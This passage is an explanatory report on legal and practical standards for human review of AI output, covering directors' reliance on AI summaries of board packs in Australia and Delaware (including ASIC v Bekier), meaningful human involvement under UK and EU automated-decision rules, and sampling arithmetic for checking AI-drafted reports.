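| Effect | Full protection | The reliance counts as reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise |

An independent assessment presumably requires less than checking the sources, since otherwise directors could hardly rely on anyone. It means reading the advice, considering whether it makes sense, and asking about anything that doesn't. Courts consider how well the director knows the company, so a director with ten years on the board should notice more than one who joined last month.

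Directors can also lose Delaware's full protection in several ways, which the state's Supreme Court listed in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a Disney executive's severance pay. For example, directors aren't protected if they didn't actually rely on the expert, or if they ignored an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

Neither section covers executives who aren't on the board, but Australian courts also let them rely on others to some extent. A director who falls outside section 189 hasn't necessarily broken the law, because someone must still prove that the director was careless.

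### Whether an AI summary qualifies

Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, doubts that section 189 guarantees any protection to a director who uploads the board papers to a chatbot and reads only its summary. An expert under that section must be a person, and a chatbot is not a person, an employee or a committee. Bell gave this view in a lecture, so no court has to follow it, but the wording of the section supports it.

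For any sentence the chatbot copied exactly, the director could fairly reply that it only passed on information employees had prepared, but no employee chose what the chatbot left out.

A director who hasn't read the papers would also find it hard to show that they made an independent assessment, and Bell adds that nobody may be able to explain how the AI system reached its output.

Delaware's section is slightly wider because it also covers the company's records. A lawyer might argue that an AI summary becomes a record once someone saves it in the company's system for board papers. That argument seems weak, because it would let a company protect its directors' reliance on almost any text by saving it. I know of no decision on this in either place.

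If an employee uses AI to prepare a summary, checks it and sends it to the board, the information comes from a person. Bell thinks a director may then need reason to believe the employee is competent at using AI as well as in the subject. He suggests boards require managers to state whether they used AI, how they verified the output, and whether they consider it reliable.

The Hoover Institution has raised the related problem of a director who shares a private AI analysis with the rest of the board. In Australia, the other directors could invoke section 189 only if the analysis concerned matters within that director's authority, and many non-executives have no authority to analyse papers on the board's behalf. Some scholars cited by Bell think legislators may need to amend the reliance provisions as machines produce more of the information boards receive.

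### Two older cases on the limits of reliance

Directors can lose their protection even when a person gave them the information. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered the sale of Trans Union, which leased railway cars. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, suggested a price of $55 a share to the buyer, then described the deal to the board in a 20-minute oral presentation. The directors had no written summary and no valuation of the company, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. They approved the sale after about two hours.

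The court found the directors grossly negligent, even though several were experienced in business and the $55 price was 48% above the last closing price. It reasoned that a premium over the market price didn't show what the whole company was worth, and that the directors hadn't asked how Van Gorkom arrived at $55.

Section 141(e) didn't protect the directors. The court accepted that a report can be oral, but Van Gorkom's didn't qualify because he was uninformed about the agreement's essential terms. That reasoning could be a problem for anyone who relies on a summary by a person or an AI without knowing whether its author read the original.

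The decision alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware began to let companies exempt them from paying damages for carelessness, which many did. A Delaware director who relies on a bad summary may therefore have broken a duty but owe shareholders no damages.

Australia's best-known case on reading board papers is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), brought by the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The directors of Centro, a shopping centre group, had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. As a result, investors could not see how much Centro might have to pay within a year.

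The directors had relied on the finance staff and on the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, both of whom had missed the errors. Justice Middleton still found the directors in breach. The law required them to approve the accounts themselves, and they knew enough about Centro's debts to have seen the problem by reading the accounts carefully. They had to understand what they were approving and ask questions where necessary, though he didn't expect them to have "infinite knowledge or ability" (quoted in Bell). The non-executives received no fine or disqualification.

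### What the Star board was told

The Federal Court returned to these questions in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026). ASIC had sued 11 directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment for failing to take enough care over the risks of money laundering and criminal activity. Many of the allegations concerned junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money.

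Star's managers knew much more about these risks than its non-executive directors did. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) describes how some of the information changed or disappeared on its way to the board:

| What Star had | What the non-executive directors received |
|---|---|
| A report that a junket operator, Mr Qin, had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering | The report, in an appendix to a paper in a 235-page pack; the paper did not draw attention to it |
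| Reports by the accountants KPMG that found deficiencies in how Star vetted and monitored junkets | A summary that left out these deficiencies and said managers had agreed on actions |
| Evidence of unacceptable cash dealings in a private gaming room used by Suncity, Star's largest junket | A subtle reference to compliance "concerns" in a lengthy paper, along with other documents that misinformed the board |
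| A Hong Kong Jockey Club report that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises" | Nothing from the company's chief lawyer, who had a copy |

The directors also had some reason to feel reassured. A 2016 independent report for the casino regulator had found Star's controls adequate, and a 2017 review by the government's anti-money-laundering agency had been positive.

At trial, the non-executives argued that the board packs were too large for anyone to realistically read and absorb in full. Some papers had arrived only minutes before a meeting. Justice Michael Lee rejected the argument, writing that "Directors cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information", as quoted in Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*. He complained of "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs", according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the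 employment and safety context*. Like Justice Middleton in *Healey*, he held that a board can control what it receives, so directors who get too much should demand better papers.

Yet he dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

### Why the non-executives won and the executives lost

The judge required directors to read their papers but cleared directors who had missed a warning in them. Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* reports that the judge even accepted that no rational person could properly evaluate every page in the time available. The two rulings are consistent because rejecting the directors' excuse did not prove that they had been careless in the ways ASIC alleged.

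ASIC had to show that a reasonable non-executive director, with the information these directors had at the time, would have taken particular steps. Two of the disputed decisions raised the credit limits of long-standing junket customers. The judge thought directors could appropriately focus on whether those customers could repay, and could assume that managers were still watching for criminal links and would clearly report anything serious.

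The board raised Qin's credit limit in November 2017, but the pack with the report about him didn't arrive until December. The board raised Suncity's limit in February 2018, and KPMG didn't report until May. Reading every page of those documents might have prompted questions, but it couldn't have changed either vote.

ASIC also argued that reasonable directors would have asked for more information, discovered the risks and then acted. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that the judge rejected this because what the directors would have learned by asking doesn't show that they had a reason to ask. Steps that depend on information an officer never had are likewise irrelevant, according to the court's own list of the judgment's main points, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026).

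ASIC's allegations against the executives weakened the rest of its case, because if managers should have told the board about serious risks, the directors could reasonably expect them to do so. The non-executive directors chose not to give evidence, and ASIC had to prove its case largely from documents.

*Healey* is different because the directors had to approve the accounts themselves, and they knew the facts that made the accounts wrong. At Star, the most important facts often either didn't reach the board or reached it in a form that didn't show their importance.

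A reasonable objection to this result is that directors who ask few questions learn less, and are then harder to hold responsible for what they didn't know. The judge also seems to have been uneasy about this board, writing that its records were not a portrait of directors "actively pressing management with difficult questions". The law limits the problem by requiring directors to investigate anything that would make a prudent person suspicious, but this only works if they receive enough information to become suspicious.

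The other limit is executives' duty to pass on bad news. In *ASIC and The Star*, Hanrahan (2026) reports that Justice Lee found the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached his duty of care in four of the seven alleged instances. Bekier knew that the risks were higher than the board papers suggested. He couldn't claim the protection that Australian law gives to honest business judgments, partly because he had never made a conscious decision about Suncity.

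ASIC proved all three of its claims against Paula Martin, Star's company secretary and most senior lawyer. She had removed information about Suncity from a colleague's draft of a board paper. She argued that she reported only to the chief executive and had a duty to tell the board only what it asked about. The judge held that she should have told the board about serious risks it didn't know of, but did not have to recommend that Star stop dealing with the junkets.

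Both executives had also failed to deal properly with misleading letters to Star's bank, which disguised gambling withdrawals as spending on hotels and entertainment. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. The court fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years. Both have appealed. ASIC is not appealing the decision on the non-executive directors. Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial.

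### What the judge said about AI

No one in the case had used AI to read board papers, but Justice Lee discussed it as a possible response to overload. He thought it would be naive to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He saw nothing inherently wrong with such help, which "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". In his view, any use should be "controlled and transparent", under a policy the board has formally adopted.

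He also wrote that AI summaries are no substitute for careful reading and that boards should receive papers they can digest without AI, according to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026).

The judge didn't need any of this to decide the case. Lawyers call such remarks obiter dicta, and later courts can follow them but don't have to. Bell has endorsed the remark about control and transparency, which makes it more persuasive but still not binding. The rejection of volume as an excuse has stronger legal authority because it follows *Healey*, where the directors lost, though it may not have been essential in *Bekier* either, since the directors won.

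Lawyers differ on how encouraging the remarks are. Ashurst thinks that using AI may sometimes be advisable, while Maddocks sees no clear pathway for directors to use it in carrying out their duties. Much depends on whether the director has read the board pack. In *The role of AI in corporate governance*, Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) suggest reviewing the pack and then asking an AI system questions about it, such as whether the board has considered a similar acquisition before. A director who reads the pack first can use AI without depending on it to find every warning.

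Directors' institutes give similar advice. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, encourages boards to discuss AI openly and treats it as an aid to judgment. One director it quotes gave an AI system news of a takeover and asked what two famous business thinkers would want to know. This use is fairly safe, because if the system misses a question, the director is no worse off than without it.

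An article in the magazine of NACD, the US directors' association, is more sceptical. It argues that a director can only know whether an AI summary of a report is good by reading the whole report, which defeats the purpose of the summary. This is a little too strong, because a director could check selected parts of the report, although that could easily miss something the summary left out. The article's preferred solution is better papers from management, which the judges in both Australian cases also wanted.

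Many directors use AI before their boards have adopted a policy on it. Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. Use appears more limited in the Australian institute's research, although directors may be reluctant to admit using AI if their company prohibits it.

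### A warning on page 312

Suppose an Australian bus company plans to buy land for a new depot. An engineer warns in an appendix to the 400-page board pack that the site floods. A non-executive director has a chatbot summarise the pack and reads only the two-page summary, which doesn't mention flooding. She votes for the purchase, and the depot floods the following winter.

Several things would count against her. She had page 312 and can't use the length of the pack as an excuse. Section 189 probably doesn't let her rely on the chatbot, and she didn't independently assess its summary. Her position would be worse if she knew the land was beside a river, or if the company had banned the chatbot.

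It would be worse still if management's covering paper had mentioned the flood risk and the chatbot had left it out. The managers would then have given the kind of warning that Star's executives failed to give, and she would have missed it only because she chose not to read the paper.

She has a better defence if the covering paper didn't mention flooding. The warning would then resemble the report on Qin, which was in an appendix that nobody had pointed out. ASIC would have to prove that a reasonable director would have noticed page 312 and acted differently. Her defence would be stronger if she had read the main papers in full, used AI only to search the appendices, and asked managers about risks to the site. It might also help if colleagues who read the pack themselves had missed the warning, though they may all have been careless.

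Her conversation with the chatbot could become evidence for either side. Skadden's *Do's and Don'ts of Using AI* (2025) warns that regulators and opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain such records. Asking "Are there any problems with the site?" would suggest that she was trying to find out, while asking for "the two-minute version" would not. Deleting the conversation is risky. Bell describes a Delaware case in which the chief executive of the games company Krafton followed ChatGPT's plan for avoiding a large payment and later deleted the logs. The chatbot's answers still became evidence against him at trial.

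Now suppose that the company's property manager wrote the two-page summary. Because he is an employee, the law presumes that the director's reliance on it was reasonable if she had good reason to think him competent, acted in good faith and assessed what he wrote. ASIC could still try to prove that her reliance was unreasonable, since page 312 was in her pack. She would be safest if the board had received only the summary, as happened with the KPMG reports, and nothing in it looked suspicious.

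More of the responsibility would then fall on the people who prepared and approved the summary. A senior executive who knew about the flooding and let the board decide without that information would be in much the same position as Bekier and Martin. If the property manager had an AI system write the summary and never opened the appendix, he may not have known about the flooding. The director's defence would then depend partly on whether she had reason to believe he checked the summary before sending it. That may be hard to show if the board has never asked its managers how they use AI.

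## When regulators count a human review as real

Suppose a city's new bus depot will need fewer mechanics. An AI system scores all 60 mechanics on their attendance and repair records and recommends 12 for redundancy. A manager approves the list after two minutes, an average of two seconds for each of the 60. It is hard to say that the manager, rather than the system, chose the 12.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they sign, even if they haven't read it. Data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, can instead disregard a person's approval. If the manager's approval was only nominal, the law treats the decision as automated, and the city takes on extra duties. It may have to tell the mechanics about the automated decision, hear their objections and have somebody look at their cases again. Without a test of whether the manager's review was real,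 any employer could avoid these duties by paying someone to click "approve".

The depot report itself falls outside these rules, because it doesn't decide anything about a particular person.

### UK law since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. They have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

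Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person played a "meaningful" part in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as reliability. The rules cover only significant decisions, those with a legal effect (such as refusing a benefit) or a similarly serious effect (such as rejecting a job application).

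The old Article 22 banned solely automated decisions of this kind, with a few exceptions. The new articles allow most of them, provided the organisation has safeguards. Under Article 22C, it must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in a passage quoted by Inside Privacy.

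Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such information only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, whether human involvement in certain kinds of case counts as meaningful. They could use this power to tighten or loosen the test.

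Article 22A requires more than an opportunity for a human to change the decision, but the Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. The manager who spent two seconds on each mechanic would pass, because she could have removed a name even though she didn't consider doing so.

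### What the draft guidance expects of a reviewer

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO published its interpretation on 31 March 2026 in draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
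- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect. The people who designed the system don't count as reviewers, because they finished their work long before it assessed anyone. The ICO expects organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

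In one of the draft's examples, the ICO counts a human review as meaningful because a human resources manager, after a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. In another, it counts a bank's decisions as solely automated because software decides who gets a higher credit limit and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

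The five factors don't settle whether a reviewer may work from a summary. Suppose the manager considers every case by reading an AI-written paragraph about each mechanic, but one paragraph leaves out that most of the mechanic's absences were for hospital treatment. Under the last factor, her review seems inadequate because she didn't take relevant data into account. The city could reply that she had no reason to suspect anything was missing, but this would be more convincing if she had opened at least the files of the 12 people she was about to dismiss.

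The final guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), so there are no changes to the draft to report. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and a July version of the ICO's *Technology* page gave the publication date as "Winter 2026". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code should matter more than the guidance because the ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

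### What the regulator found in recruitment

Along with the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of how employers use automated tools to hire people. It draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it.

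Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at each candidate's score and then chose by hand who would advance. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

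The same recruitment round can therefore include both kinds of decision. A person reviews the successful candidates, but unsuccessful ones may get only a score. This is a poor way to catch mistakes, because a strong candidate whom the tool wrongly marks red never reaches a person who might notice, while a weak candidate marked green will at least have an interview.

The time needed to review applications helps explain why managers do this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If a manager spent five minutes on each, the work would take 833 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Employers buy the tools to avoid that work, and the ICO accepts a tension between saving time and reviewing every candidate.

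Employers have two lawful options. They can make sure that a person properly considers each candidate at each stage, or they can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Many employers in the study had done neither. They didn't think their decisions were automated, so they hadn't told candidates that they were, although many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection.

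If an applicant answers "no" to a question about the right to work in the UK, software can reject them without triggering the rules on automated decisions, because it only applies a condition that a person set in advance. By contrast, the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* treats rejection for a low "fit" score as an automated decision, even if the employer chose the pass mark. The difference is that the software has to evaluate the applicant to produce the score.

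The study was not an audit. The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers fell short, and it didn't look at what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere.

The findings also cast doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, and notes that organisations often label them "decision support". But the recruitment study found that employers often used this label for systems that were making the decisions. The same assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked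 its outputs. This figure is self-reported, like the accounts from chatbot users and code reviewers, and may overstate how much checking takes place.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling in the EU

The EU still has the original Article 22, which allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the EU and UK tests for a real review are similar. If a review fails the test, a UK employer can usually continue if it adds safeguards, but an EU employer must also fit one of Article 22's three exceptions.

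The EU's highest court extended the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to National Law Review, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

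The court was worried that a gap in the law would leave applicants with nobody to ask about their score, because a lender usually can't explain how a bureau calculated it and the bureau could say it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow the score to count as drawing on it "strongly". Michalsons notes that the case went back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption applied.

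For the mechanics, this means an EU city would have to look beyond its own manager. If it bought the scores from a software company and nearly always followed them, the company might also have made an automated decision. However, the ruling concerned a probability of repayment, and applying it to an AI-written summary that doesn't score anyone would be a bigger step.

Neither a reviewer nor the person being scored has much chance of spotting a wrong score if they can't find out what it is based on. Germany's top civil court addressed this problem for the people being scored in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and can't refuse simply by calling this a trade secret.

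In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, the largest fine under Article 22 so far, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case does little to show how much review is enough. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters its policies include human reviews.

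The same authority had addressed the harder question in a 2025 draft. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that, under the draft, reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when a case calls for it. The European Commission has meanwhile proposed rewriting Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify. European regulators plan joint enforcement on automated hiring next year, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

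### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes most systems for selecting job applicants, evaluating staff and scoring people's credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

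These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | What the reviewer has to do | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, as the draft guidance reads them | Consider each case before the decision takes effect, with the power and training to change it | Make such a review possible for every decision, or provide the four safeguards |
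| EU GDPR Article 22 | Carry out more than a token review | Otherwise, fit one of the exceptions and provide any safeguards it requires |
| The SCHUFA ruling | Avoid drawing strongly on a score from another company | If it produces such scores, comply with Article 22 itself |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system, watch for automation bias, and step in when necessary | Design the system for oversight (supplier); appoint capable people and support them (user) |

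A system could meet Article 14 and still produce solely automated decisions. The supplier might provide clear explanations and a prominent "override" button, and the employer might train its managers well, but the review is nominal if the managers reject every candidate marked red without reading the application. Data protection law complements Article 14's design requirements because it covers what happened to the individual candidate.

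### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna provides one of the clearest examples of nominal review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company will pay for. If the two don't match, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor, who can reject claims in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

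Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple technology to check codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that patients and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can mislead, because a doctor who spends a minute on 50 claims for the same test and diagnosis may have made one sensible judgement that applies to them all. But patients with the same codes can have different reasons for a test. ProPublica described a man whose doctor suspected a deficiency and ordered a vitamin D test. Cigna refused to pay, but an independent reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary, which the codes alone could not have shown.

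A UK insurer that worked like this would meet some of the ICO's factors. The doctors were qualified, had the authority to approve a claim, and acted before the refusal went out. But they almost certainly wouldn't meet the factor on considering the relevant data, since 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a patient's file. The case also shows that looking only at a reviewer's credentials is a weak test.

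The insurer's better argument would be that PxDx made no decision of its own. If the system only applies a list that people wrote in advance, it resembles the question about the right to work. The comparison is not exact, because having a work permit is a matter of fact, while deciding whether a patient needed a test requires a medical assessment. If the ICO rejected the argument, the insurer would have to add the four safeguards and, because diagnoses are health data, also meet one of the conditions in Article 22B.

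American patients have relied on different law. In July 2023, Cigna members brought a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. One issue was whether Cigna could let an algorithm decide what was medically necessary when the members' plans gave that decision to a medical director. At that stage the judge had to assume the members' allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked or whether the company had broken the law.

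### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what they require. People accept bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell which is which. Yet the promise that a person will check makes the public more willing to accept a flawed system, and that person can then be blamed for its failures.

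Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's first point, and the ICO's five factors don't fully address it. A well-trained manager with full authority could spend 20 minutes on each mechanic's file and still accept a score that counts hospital appointments as unexplained absences. She would probably pass the test, because it concerns whether she was properly involved, not how well she found errors.

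The best reply to Green is that the UK and EU tests remove the legal benefit of adding a reviewer who makes no difference. An employer that rubber-stamps the system's rejections has to treat the system as the decision-maker, tell candidates so, and let them object. A candidate who objects can supply facts the software never had, such as the reason for a gap in employment, and the person handling the objection has fewer cases and something specific to investigate.

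This reply depends on regulators enforcing the test and on people using their rights. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In a Dutch survey described by PPC Land, nearly two in five people didn't know they could ask for human intervention. People who don't know their rejection was automated are even less likely to ask.

Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval for both before deployment. The evidence requirement would be a useful addition to the ICO's test, and private employers could meet it too. They could mix some deliberately wrong scores into a trial and count how many their managers correct. If the managers miss most of them, the employer should assume that the system is making the decisions, however long the managers spend on each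 file.

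## Review procedures and records that make a check substantive

The manager's firm allows her three hours, which is enough time to open the sources for 18 of the depot report's 40 statements. How far the director can rely on her approval depends on which 18 she picks, what she reads first and what she writes down.

### Linking each statement to a passage

When a footnote cites only a 90-page set of accounts, the reviewer has to search the accounts for the figure. If the footnote also gives the page and quotes the line, she can check the figure much faster. The firm can have its AI system attach the supporting passage to every statement as it drafts, and send back any statement that lacks one.

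*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into a table. It shows how closely each value matches the paper's text and finds the three paragraphs most likely to support it. In four projects, scientists spent an average of 3 to 13 minutes checking and correcting the data from each paper, and changed between 3% and 35% of the values. The study had no comparison group without links to the source text, so it doesn't show how much time the links saved.

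A linked source can also be wrong. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI*, Hashimoto and Tomai (2026) had nine AI agents repeatedly analyse a database of materials that turn heat into electricity. Another AI system then answered questions and cited the agents' records. In an early trial, a number in one cited record was labelled a machine learning prediction, but it came from a fixed formula. The citation let the researchers trace the wrong label back to the creation of the record.

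### How much a random check can find

Suppose the manager picks statements at random. The chance that *n* checks miss all three wrong statements is:

(40 − *n*) × (39 − *n*) × (38 − *n*) / (40 × 39 × 38)

| Statements checked | Chance of missing all three errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 18 | 16% |
| 24 | 5.7% |
| 25 | 4.6% |

If the reviewer makes five checks, she will miss all three errors about two times in three. To reduce that chance to below 5%, she needs 25 checks, which would take more than four hours at ten minutes each. Even then, she would have only a 23% chance of opening the sources for all three errors.

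The figures in the table apply only if she recognises every error once she has the source open. The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught only 31% of errors that depended on definitions. If she catches errors at the same rate, each independently of the others, she has a 33% chance of missing all three (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69) even after checking all 40 statements. If all three depend on the same definition, she may catch or miss them together, and the chance of missing all three could be as high as 69%.

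The crowdworkers caught errors like swapped digits 82% of the time, so the chance of missing all three is below 1%. Checking more statements is therefore a good way to find copying errors. For errors of definition, bringing in someone who knows how the garages keep their accounts would probably help more.

People can also read too much into a sample with no errors. If 9.5% of a large collection were wrong, a random sample of 30 items would still contain no errors about one time in 20 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A reviewer who finds no errors in 30 items can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Roughly the same limit applies to the 30 flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff read. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a reviewer would need to check 299 random items and find no errors.

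### Choosing statements by their consequences

The manager can use her three hours better by first identifying which statements would change the decision if they were wrong. If there are eight, including the one about the repair bill, she checks all eight, then checks ten of the other 32 at random.

She is now certain to open the source for the repair bill, which 18 random checks would include only 45% of the time. But she is more likely to miss both of the other errors (47% of the time instead of 30%). This is a good trade if those errors wouldn't affect the decision.

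The ten random checks are still worthwhile because she may have misjudged which statements matter. If she found an error among them, she would also know that the remaining 22 need attention. A program should pick the ten at random after the draft is final, so nobody can favour statements that are easy to check.

Auditors select some items for their importance and sample others. The examples in the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, include every cheque over $10,000 and every 40th invoice from a stated starting number. The arithmetic supports combining the two methods, but there is little direct evidence on how well reviewers of AI-produced work judge which statements matter most.

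### Reading the source before the AI's account

The manager should read the source before each statement she checks, and write down what she takes from it. Someone who has just read that repair costs will fall by 20% will tend to look for "20%" on the page and may stop reading once they find it. A colleague could help by giving her only a question, such as "According to the study, what would happen to repair costs?"

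The evidence for having reviewers do their own work before looking at the AI's is only suggestive. One analyst in Gu and colleagues' study worked out an approach before comparing it with the AI's, and the medical students in the Yale study wrote their own notes first. Neither study tested people approving a report.

Reading first also helps reviewers notice omissions. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had the same language model review research on food systems from two selections of papers, which overlapped by only 20%. The review was mainstream and politically neutral when the model chose the papers, but critical and attentive to power when the researchers chose them. Nobody had asked for either orientation.

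A reader with only one of these reviews could check every citation and still not discover what the other review's selection of sources would have added. The depot manager should therefore read the list of documents in the project folder before she opens the report and note what she expects it to cover, such as flooding if the folder contains a flood survey.

### Recalculating the figures that matter

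Reviewers can catch some errors by checking the arithmetic. Suppose a city has 150 buses, and a report gives a total repair bill of 1.2 million and a cost of 14,000 per bus. Dividing 1.2 million by 150 gives 8,000, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The reviewer then checks the city's accounts and finds a repair bill of 2.1 million, which works out to 14,000 per bus, so the report's total is wrong.

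Several checks can miss an error in a more complicated calculation. The agents that Hashimoto and Tomai studied were supposed to record zT, a measure of how well a material converts heat into electricity. Some of the original data gave Z instead, which must be multiplied by the temperature to get zT. For one sample at 231 kelvin, the agents stored 0.00266 as zT, although the correct value was 0.00266 × 231, or about 0.61.

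Six of the agents' twelve analyses that predicted zT contained unconverted values. Removing the affected rows barely changed the models' overall accuracy scores, but in one analysis, the measured advantage of nanostructured iron silicide over the ordinary material fell from 69% to 36%. A reviewer who recalculated only the overall score would have missed this problem.

In a related set of analyses, the same kind of mistake produced values that were too high. An AI validator recommended keeping them because they were below the permitted maximum of 3.5. Such limits catch absurd numbers but can miss values in the wrong units that fall within the range.

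A reviewer can recalculate a figure only if somebody has kept the data. Hashimoto and Tomai tried to reproduce the reported accuracy of 100 analyses from the agents' saved predictions and succeeded for 13, while 81 had no usable file. The depot manager should ask for the invoices, code and intermediate tables along with the draft, because they may be gone by the time somebody questions a figure.

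### Fixing the version and being able to refuse

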